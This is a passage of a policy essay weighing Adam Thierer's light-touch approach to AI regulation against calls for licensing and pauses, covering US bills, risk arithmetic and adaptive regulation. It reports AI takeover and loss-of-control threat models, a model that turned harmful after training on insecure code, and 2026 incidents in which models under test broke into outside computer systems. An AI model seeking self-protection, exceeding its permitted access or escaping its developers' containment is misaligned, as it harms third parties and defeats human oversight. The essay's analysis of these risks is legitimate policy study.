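Thierer would regulate what AI systems do rather than the computing power that goes into them. In March 2024 testimony to a House subcommittee, he recommended starting with an inventory of the powers that the government's 436 departments already have. Agencies can order recalls and act against deceptive practices, and civil rights law applies to a decision whether or not an algorithm made it. Congress could then fill the gaps one at a time, through separate laws on subjects such as driverless cars and data privacy, and give enforcers more money or training where they need it.

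In the same testimony, he asks Congress to extend Section 230's liability shield to new AI systems so that lawsuits don't overwhelm developers. His plan could therefore leave people with neither prior approval nor lawsuits to protect them from harm caused by what a chatbot writes.

Thierer relies mainly on soft law between countries, meaning standards, codes and guidance that shape conduct without binding anyone. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, and engineering associations have written ethical standards. He suggests that an international body coordinate this work, and perhaps arrange audits and award seals of approval to developers who follow good practice. He argues that small groups of friendly countries could act faster than the United Nations, and that rival governments should keep talking, as Washington and Moscow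 did over their Cold War hotline. In February 2023 more than 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for responsible military use of AI, but Thierer concedes that each could interpret the text as it liked.

He allows firmer measures against malicious uses, where treaties, sanctions and other agreements can help. For autonomous weapons he sees merit in three of Bostrom's proposals: restricting access to key materials, making attackers more likely to get caught, and assessing risks more carefully.

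Soft law can change quickly, which is an advantage in a field that moves as fast as AI. Its weakness is that the developer who most needs inspecting may be the least willing to cooperate. Thierer's model for a coordinating body is the IAEA, which sets safety standards, as he says, but also sends inspectors into countries that have accepted binding safeguards. An AI agency with comparable powers would be much closer to the global regulator he opposes.

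### The technopanic primer

*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, May 2024) collects alarming essays and opinion pieces about AI, most of them from 2023, and presents them as signs of a technopanic. This is Thierer's word for intense public or political alarm that he thinks exceeds the evidence about a new technology. The collection includes Yudkowsky's essay and a call by Michael Cuenco, an editor at the journal *American Affairs*, for an indefinite ban on AI and a "Butlerian Jihad", named after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. The paper also traces news coverage from June 2022, when a Google engineer claimed that a chatbot was sentient, to a *Time* cover a year later about "The End of Humanity".

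Weiss-Blatt and colleagues argue that news outlets competed to publish the most frightening headline, and that such fear pushes politicians toward rules that stop useful innovation. They list signs of panic in writing, including quasi-religious language, repeated allusions to films such as *The Terminator*, calls for sweeping controls, and no mention of what those controls would cost.

The collection shows that prominent people made extreme proposals in leading publications. It can't show how typical those proposals were, because Weiss-Blatt and colleagues chose the pieces for being extreme. A random sample of AI coverage would be better evidence about the press. But even a perfect study of the press would provide very little evidence about the risk itself, since journalists can exaggerate a real danger or ignore one.

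Calls for sweeping controls are a particularly poor sign of panic, because someone with good evidence of a coming catastrophe would make them too. Some of the collected passages also contain arguments that deserve an answer. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition will favor AI systems that protect themselves, and that people will give more and more power to systems they cannot reliably control. He may be wrong, but a critic would have to examine the competition and the controls to show it. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues partly accept the point, writing that calling the reaction a technopanic "does not mean that the underlying technologies are harmless".

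### A pause for regulators

In 2025 Thierer campaigned for a pause on new AI regulation rather than on AI development. His learning-period moratorium would stop US states from enforcing new AI-specific laws for a set time. Existing law would still apply, and lawmakers would use the time to find out which problems needed new rules. In comments to a House committee that April, Thierer proposed applying the moratorium to certain new federal rules as well. He reported that legislators across the country had introduced more than 900 AI bills in three months, compared with 743 in all of 2024. Most bills never become law, but even a few conflicting laws could be expensive for a small company that sells nationwide. At a minimum, Thierer wanted to stop states from regulating the capabilities of the most advanced models, as a California bill would have done if the governor hadn't vetoed it in 2024.

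Thierer cites as precedents a 1998 law that stopped states from imposing discriminatory taxes on the internet and a 2004 law that held back federal regulation of commercial human spaceflight. Both restrictions have lasted much longer than the term "learning period" suggests. Congress made the first permanent in 2016, and the second runs until 2028. The spaceflight law limits rules that protect people who choose to fly, but operators still need a federal license to launch, partly for the safety of people on the ground. An AI catastrophe would harm people who had never agreed to the risk, so the spaceflight precedent supports his argument less than it first appears to.

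A moratorium is also in tension with Thierer's belief in trial and error, since fifty states trying different laws would produce evidence that a moratorium prevents. He can answer that a bad state law affects companies and customers far outside the state, and that laws are harder to withdraw than products. The expiry dates that he and Skorup proposed in 2013 would address the second problem without a moratorium.

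In May 2025 the House passed a much blunter version as part of a budget bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". The provision covered existing state AI laws and left federal agencies free to regulate. An article in Lawfare objected that it would keep states from acting even though Congress had set no standards of its own. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to remove the provision.

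Thierer kept pressing for a national framework, and competition with China became a larger part of his case. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “DeepSeek”* (2025), he told a House subcommittee that he was "stunned" by how fast China had caught up with the United States in AI. That September, he urged another subcommittee to act promptly on a national framework, according to the R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review*.

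The White House also wanted a national AI framework. In January 2026 its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, gave House members few details of the plan, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026). The framework, released in March, included federal preemption, under which federal law overrides state law. That month Blackburn, who had led the fight against the moratorium, released her own 291-page draft (Free State Foundation, 2026). In June a House Republican and a House Democrat proposed preempting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Congress had enacted none of these plans by early December.

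Thierer did not support every compromise that would secure preemption. In June 2026 the press reported a possible deal in which technology companies would support several online safety bills in return for some preemption. In the R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (2026), he and Josh Withrow called it a bad deal and urged the companies to reject it.

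### The return of bans and licensing

Proposals for prior approval and pauses had meanwhile returned to Congress. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill requiring developers of advanced AI to get the Energy Department's approval before deployment. The bill would also require the department to recommend measures against superintelligence, possibly including nationalization, a provision the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) called ominous. A year later Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligent AI and pausing other advanced AI development.

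Thierer and Nicholas Thielman replied in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). They cite a projection of $10.3 trillion in AI investment between 2025 and 2032 and warn of damage to growth, national security and free speech. They also see a contradiction, because Sanders had earlier proposed funding public programs from AI companies' returns, which a pause would reduce. But a politician may want both a share of an industry's profits and limits on what it does, just as governments tax tobacco while trying to cut smoking. Thierer and Thielman are guessing at motives when they suggest that the real purpose is government control rather than safety.

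They have a better point when they call the pause "indeterminate". Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would keep it in place until a new federal regulator was running and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The Act sets no date for this, so a slow or hostile agency could make a temporary halt last for years.

### Where allied writers differ

Thierer's allies agree with him about bans and differ mainly in how much new law they would accept. Daniel Castro, president of the technology-policy think tank ITIF, called the Sanders-Casar ban "a profound mistake" in a statement but added that policymakers should keep taking the questions about advanced AI seriously (ITIF, 2026). In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Cato's Londono (2026) expects the Congress elected in November to want heavy regulation and the president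 to be ready to veto it. Londono hopes the result will be a light law that deals with "core concerns". Thierer also wants a federal framework, but in 2025 he mainly wanted to hold off new rules.

Longe (2026), in *The White House Got AI Right. Congress Could Still Get It Wrong*, is more open than Thierer to passing preemption as part of a package. Longe, who works at the James Madison Institute in Florida, praised the White House framework, whose seven areas included child protection and preemption, as Washington's first serious attempt to govern AI. Thierer might support some child-protection measures, but he and Withrow refused to trade the online safety bills for preemption.

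Dean Ball, then a research fellow at Mercatus, has moved further toward the people who fear catastrophe. In October 2024 he wrote an essay for *Time* with Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI over its approach to safety. They proposed that leading AI companies disclose important new capabilities and publish their reasons for thinking their models are safe, and that the law protect whistleblowers. Companies could still release models without permission, but the public would learn about a dangerous capability before it hurt anyone.

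## Where the school and its critics disagree about AI, and the evidence

Ball and Kokotajlo could agree on disclosure while disagreeing about how likely a catastrophe is. People who expect a catastrophe usually want much more than disclosure.

### The case for precaution

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) is one of the fullest recent statements of the critics' case. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. They think that in the 2020s or 2030s companies may build AI that far surpasses the best human experts. They argue that developers have little understanding of how such systems work and no robust way to steer them, so a system with the wrong goals could take control from people, probably leading to extinction. They call this the default outcome of building superintelligence soon. They also fear AI-assisted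 terrorism, war between great powers and permanent dictatorship.

Nobody could learn from extinction, and some smaller failures would also be irreversible. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), anyone can copy them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Barnett and Scher expect such releases to help malicious people make biological weapons, and they think it is much easier to attack with these weapons than to defend against them.

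AI models are hard to check in advance because of how developers make them. The law professor Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, compares them with an airplane's autopilot. Programmers wrote the autopilot's rules, so investigators can trace a failure to particular code. With an AI model, people write only the learning procedure, and the computer finds the billions of calculations the model performs. Nobody can yet interpret those calculations. In one experiment she cites, researchers trained a model on examples of insecure computer code, and it also began advising people who were unhappy with their spouses to hire a hitman. Testing can uncover such surprises, but *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, concedes that developers "can't say when we've tested enough to call a system safe".

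Competition makes this worse, because a company that spends another six months on tests gives its rivals six months of sales. Each company may therefore release models sooner than it would like. A binding rule would let them all be careful at once. In September 2026, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate for mandatory standards and independent audits. In their letter, which the advocacy group ARI (2026) published, they described the most advanced systems as presenting "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity".

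Barnett and Scher want governments to first build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal capacity to monitor dangerous AI work and stop it on demand, and then use it to impose a worldwide halt, possibly for decades. They rate the risk of losing control as low under a halt and high under light regulation like today's. They admit that a halt would be hard to carry out, would delay AI's benefits, and would leave a moderate risk of locking in bad values or a bad government.

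These ratings are the judgments of two people who already favor a halt, and who mostly refer readers to earlier work for the claim that loss of control is the default outcome. But they say clearly that they think extinction is likely, which is a much stronger claim than saying it can't be ruled out.

### Can trial and error work when one error may be final?

Thierer already concedes that trial and error has limits by making a five-part exception for catastrophic harm. Extinction would clearly be catastrophic, irreversible and physical. If Barnett and Scher are right, or nearly right, that it is also probable and near, Thierer's rule supports precaution. He therefore disagrees with them mostly about how likely and how near extinction is.

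The rule is harder to defend against middling estimates. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 2,700 AI researchers about the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. Knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone a good forecaster, so the figure is weak evidence. But if 5 percent is about right, the harm isn't "highly probable", so an exception that requires all five properties doesn't apply, and the rule would allow a 1-in-20 chance of that outcome. Thierer probably thinks the true figure is far lower, but then he needs a reason for the lower figure, and technology's good record so far is a weak one.

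Defenders of trial and error can reply that people needn't learn about AI from its worst failure, because developers release increasingly capable systems, the early ones fail in small ways, and engineers correct the causes before the stakes rise. The insecure-code experiment fits this account, since researchers found the problem by trying something and watching what happened, but it also fits the critics' account, because the failure was so unlike the training that produced it. A correction that works on one model may not work on a more capable one, and Hadfield points out that nobody can predict which capabilities will emerge as models grow.

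Incident records could narrow this dispute. Before each release, developers could list the failures they expected, and outsiders could later compare the lists with what went wrong. If the lists usually included the serious failures, that would be good evidence for learning by trial, but if those failures kept coming as a surprise, relying on early warnings would look reckless. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would help supply the records. According to Rep. Lieu's office, it would require developers to report incidents and preserve forensic evidence. However, drawing conclusions about a large failure from even a perfect record of small ones would require some extrapolation.

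### Who has to prove what

Supporters of new AI laws disagree among themselves about the burden of proof. Celeste Maloy, a Republican sponsor of the proposed SAFE AI Act, thinks companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before powerful systems go into wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The July version of a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, let the government stop a model in an emergency but made the Secretary of Commerce justify the order if the developer challenged it (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

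A simple calculation helps to show what is at stake. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that prior approval costs society 100 units of benefit and halves the chance of a 10,000-unit loss. If *p* is the chance of the loss without approval, then approval saves on average

0.5 × *p* × 10,000 = 5,000*p* units.

This is more than 100 when *p* is above 2 percent. Approval saves 50 units at 1 percent and 250 at 5 percent, so it is worth its cost only in the second case.

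The 2 percent threshold depends as much on how effective the regulator is as on the size of the disaster. If approval removed only a tenth of the risk, the threshold would be 10 percent. If approval slowed careful developers and let reckless ones overtake them, it could increase the risk, and then no value of *p* would justify requiring approval.

Now suppose the evidence leaves *p* anywhere between 0.1 and 10 percent. Neither the state nor the developer can prove which side of the threshold *p* is on, so whoever has the burden of proof loses. Requiring approval wastes 95 units if *p* is really 0.1 percent, while not requiring it forgoes a net saving of 400 if *p* is really 10 percent. With these numbers, the burden should be on the developer, but with a more expensive or less effective approval system it should be on the state, so the lack of evidence alone doesn't determine who should have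 it.

The calculation breaks down when the loss has no upper limit. If the loss is a million units, the threshold falls to 0.02 percent, and if it is a billion, to 0.00002 percent. Some people count every future generation that extinction would prevent, and on the most generous counts the loss is unbounded. The threshold is then zero, and any precaution that reduces the risk at all is justified, whatever finite loss it causes. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance that pocket calculators would lead to extinction could justify banning them.

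Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, a name Yudkowsky coined. In Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him a fantastic reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however small a chance he gives the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet a good bet. Most people conclude that something is wrong with the reasoning, though they disagree about what. Some would limit how much any outcome can count, and others would ignore probabilities below some threshold.

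The objection works against anyone who says that even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction justifies a pause, but not against Barnett and Scher, who think the chance is high. At 5 percent, approval passes the test in the illustration with a loss of only 10,000 units, without counting an infinite future. Critics of precaution also face a version of the problem. Thierer argues that blocking innovation creates existential risks of its own, and if those losses are unbounded too, the calculation has an infinite loss on each side and no answer.

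Both sides also appeal to option value, the value of keeping a choice open until better information arrives. Suppose an AI model would bring 1,000 units of benefit but has a 3 percent chance of causing the 10,000-unit loss. Releasing it now is worth 1,000 − 300 = 700 units on average. Waiting a year reduces the benefit to 900. If the year's research shows for certain whether the model is dangerous, the developer can release it only if it is safe, and waiting is worth 0.97 × 900 = 873. If the research shows nothing, waiting is worth 900 − 300 = 600.

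So the case for delay depends on how much people learn during it. Supporters of a pause expect safety research to progress in that time, while Thierer expects most learning to come from use, which a pause prevents. His case for delaying new laws is also an option-value argument, and it is reasonable as long as nothing irreversible happens while legislators wait.

A better estimate of *p* would help more than any refinement of the arithmetic, but experts are far from agreeing on one. Hadfield notes that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on machine learning, are very sure that AI poses existential risks. Yann LeCun, who also shared the award, is very sure that such fears are ridiculous.

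### Are existing law and after-the-fact remedies enough?

Lawsuits encourage care because a company expects to pay for the harm it causes, but they work badly when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a developer has 500 units of assets and could cause a 10,000-unit loss. A safety measure that cuts the chance of this from 3 percent to 1 percent saves society 200 units on average, but it saves the company only 10, because the company can never pay more than 500. If the measure costs 50 units, it is worthwhile for society but loses the company money. After an extinction, no lawsuit would be possible at all.

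Thierer could answer that existing law does more than award damages. Prosecutors can bring charges, and a company's managers and investors don't want to lose everything. Governments can also require insurance, as the United States does for nuclear power plants, although that law also limits the industry's liability. These measures narrow the gap for ordinary disasters but do little about a harm that no insurer could cover.

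Some evidence comes from 2026, when several AI models under test entered the real computer systems of outside organizations, which their developers hadn't intended. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that one of these incidents, involving an OpenAI model, led to the July unveiling of the Kill Switch bill, which would let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

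These were real harms, and companies and legislators could respond to them afterwards, as the permissive approach expects. Laws against computer intrusion and negligence already existed. Breaking into a company's network is also very far from killing everyone, so the incidents are weak evidence about the probability of extinction. They are stronger evidence about control, because the developers failed to contain the models in tests they had set up themselves. That should lower anyone's confidence in a company's assurance that it can contain a stronger model.

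After-the-fact remedies also work only if someone finds out about the harm. The coalition complains in its letter that companies haven't been fully open about incidents with unreleased models. A duty to report incidents would therefore strengthen Thierer's preferred remedies without requiring companies to get permission to build anything.

The insurance market could provide independent evidence about the liability gap. If insurers sold large policies against AI disasters at a moderate price, critics would have less reason to distrust liability. If insurers excluded such disasters or charged very high premiums, that would suggest that developers are leaving much of the risk to other people. A policy for a billion-dollar accident would provide little evidence about the risk of extinction, because insurers have no reason to price a loss that would leave nobody to make a claim.

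### Would licensing or a pause work?

The United States has already tried something close to licensing. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On June 26 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to prior approval despite the order's disclaimer.

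The twelve days between OpenAI's limited launch and the reported approval suggest that review needn't take years. But OpenAI is a large company with the president's attention, and a start-up might wait longer. The administration also declined to publish its framework for such reviews, so outsiders can't judge whether the reviews make anyone safer. Export controls are existing law, which supports Thierer's point that agencies already have strong powers, but they also illustrate his fear of officials with too much discretion. The left-leaning Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions with public disclosure and court review.

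By early December, Congress had three main proposals for regulating the most advanced models, none of which is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. Only the MONITOR Act would require prior approval outright.

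| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Prior approval | Who tests the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Introduced December 3 | Yes, before release | Independent verification organizations |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer) | Discussion draft | No general license, but the government tests first and can block release | Government evaluators inside the companies |
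| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Revised version; summary released November 19 | No | Independent verification organizations |

Schiff announced the MONITOR Act in a release that Targeted News Service distributed. The service reported that the full text was still to come when Trahan released her new summary.

SAFE AI is close to prior approval in practice, because a model would have to meet government standards before release. It goes further than MONITOR in some ways. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, which matters because a rule that starts at public release can't prevent a break-in during testing. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The government could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, which is the closest any of the three comes to a pause. The emergency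 powers would begin almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

FRONTIER contains no binding federal safety standards. Its July version was arguably close to Thierer's exception, because an emergency order required an "imminent catastrophic risk" and outside verifiers would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. That version would also have displaced new state rules on catastrophic AI risk, but the revision no longer displaces stronger state laws. The separate Sanders-Casar bill remains the most restrictive proposal. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

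Capture theory predicts that the leading companies will try to shape whichever system emerges. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that it was much weaker than FRONTIER and arguably made it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law. Anthropic promised changes after safety advocates objected, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. This is good evidence that a company with a reputation for caution will still lobby over its own regulation. It fits less well with the specific prediction that big companies want strict licensing to keep rivals out, because Anthropic seems to have wanted a weaker regulator.

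Verification is a harder problem, because a licensing agency needs tests that separate safe models from dangerous ones. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized a blueprint for federal AI law for depending on evaluation methods and certified assessors that don't yet exist. An agency without good tests will either approve models by guesswork or refuse nearly all of them. Supporters of a halt would accept refusal, since they think the missing tests are the reason to stop. The institute also warned that Congress might override state laws before the federal replacement was ready, which is a problem for the order Thierer prefers.

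Thierer also expects rival states to cheat. Barnett and Scher would have governments monitor advanced chips, though they acknowledge that training may not always need so many. If developers learn to train dangerous models with far fewer chips, inspectors will have much less to find. An American license binds foreign companies only if they want to sell in America, and foreign militaries don't need to sell there.

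A trial agreement between the United States and China to inspect a few declared data centers would provide evidence that neither the school nor its critics have now. If inspectors could tell what kind of training was going on without stealing secrets, a verified pause would look much more feasible. For domestic licensing, it would help to know how often reviewers found serious problems and whether small developers got answers as quickly as OpenAI did.

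### Adaptive regulation

Adaptive regulation is a middle position in which the law starts with light duties, such as disclosure, and tightens or relaxes them as evidence arrives. Hadfield proposed a version in 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. Developers would have to register their most advanced models before deploying them in a country, and tell the government in confidence how they trained and tested each model and what risks they knew of. They wouldn't have to pass any test. Business customers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so buyers would do much of the enforcement, and foreign developers would have to register to reach the market. If a serious danger appeared, the government could suspend a model's registration and quickly halt its use.

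Hadfield's proposal avoids asking officials to judge safety before they know enough to do so. The duty to register would start just above the largest existing model because the state's knowledge ends there, and Hadfield doesn't assume that danger starts there too. Developers would still have to register a model by law before releasing it, but the government couldn't refuse registration on the grounds that the model seemed risky in theory.

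Thierer would have reason to worry about where the registry leads, because Hadfield hopes it will be a "seed crystal" for any agencies that the evidence later supports, and Thierer's second rule is against agencies built around one technology. Expiry dates like those he and Skorup proposed in 2013 would help, since legislators would have to renew the registry on the strength of what they had learned from it. Barnett and Scher would worry instead that the registry does too little. Suspending a registration stops customers from using a model, but it doesn't undo a disaster that has happened inside the developer's laboratory or recall weights that people have copied.

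An adaptive law also needs a default rule for the time between a warning and the evidence that confirms it. The July version of FRONTIER would have let the Secretary of Commerce stop a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding. A longer stop would have required a full written finding and lasted 90 days, and the Secretary could have extended it only by making a new finding.
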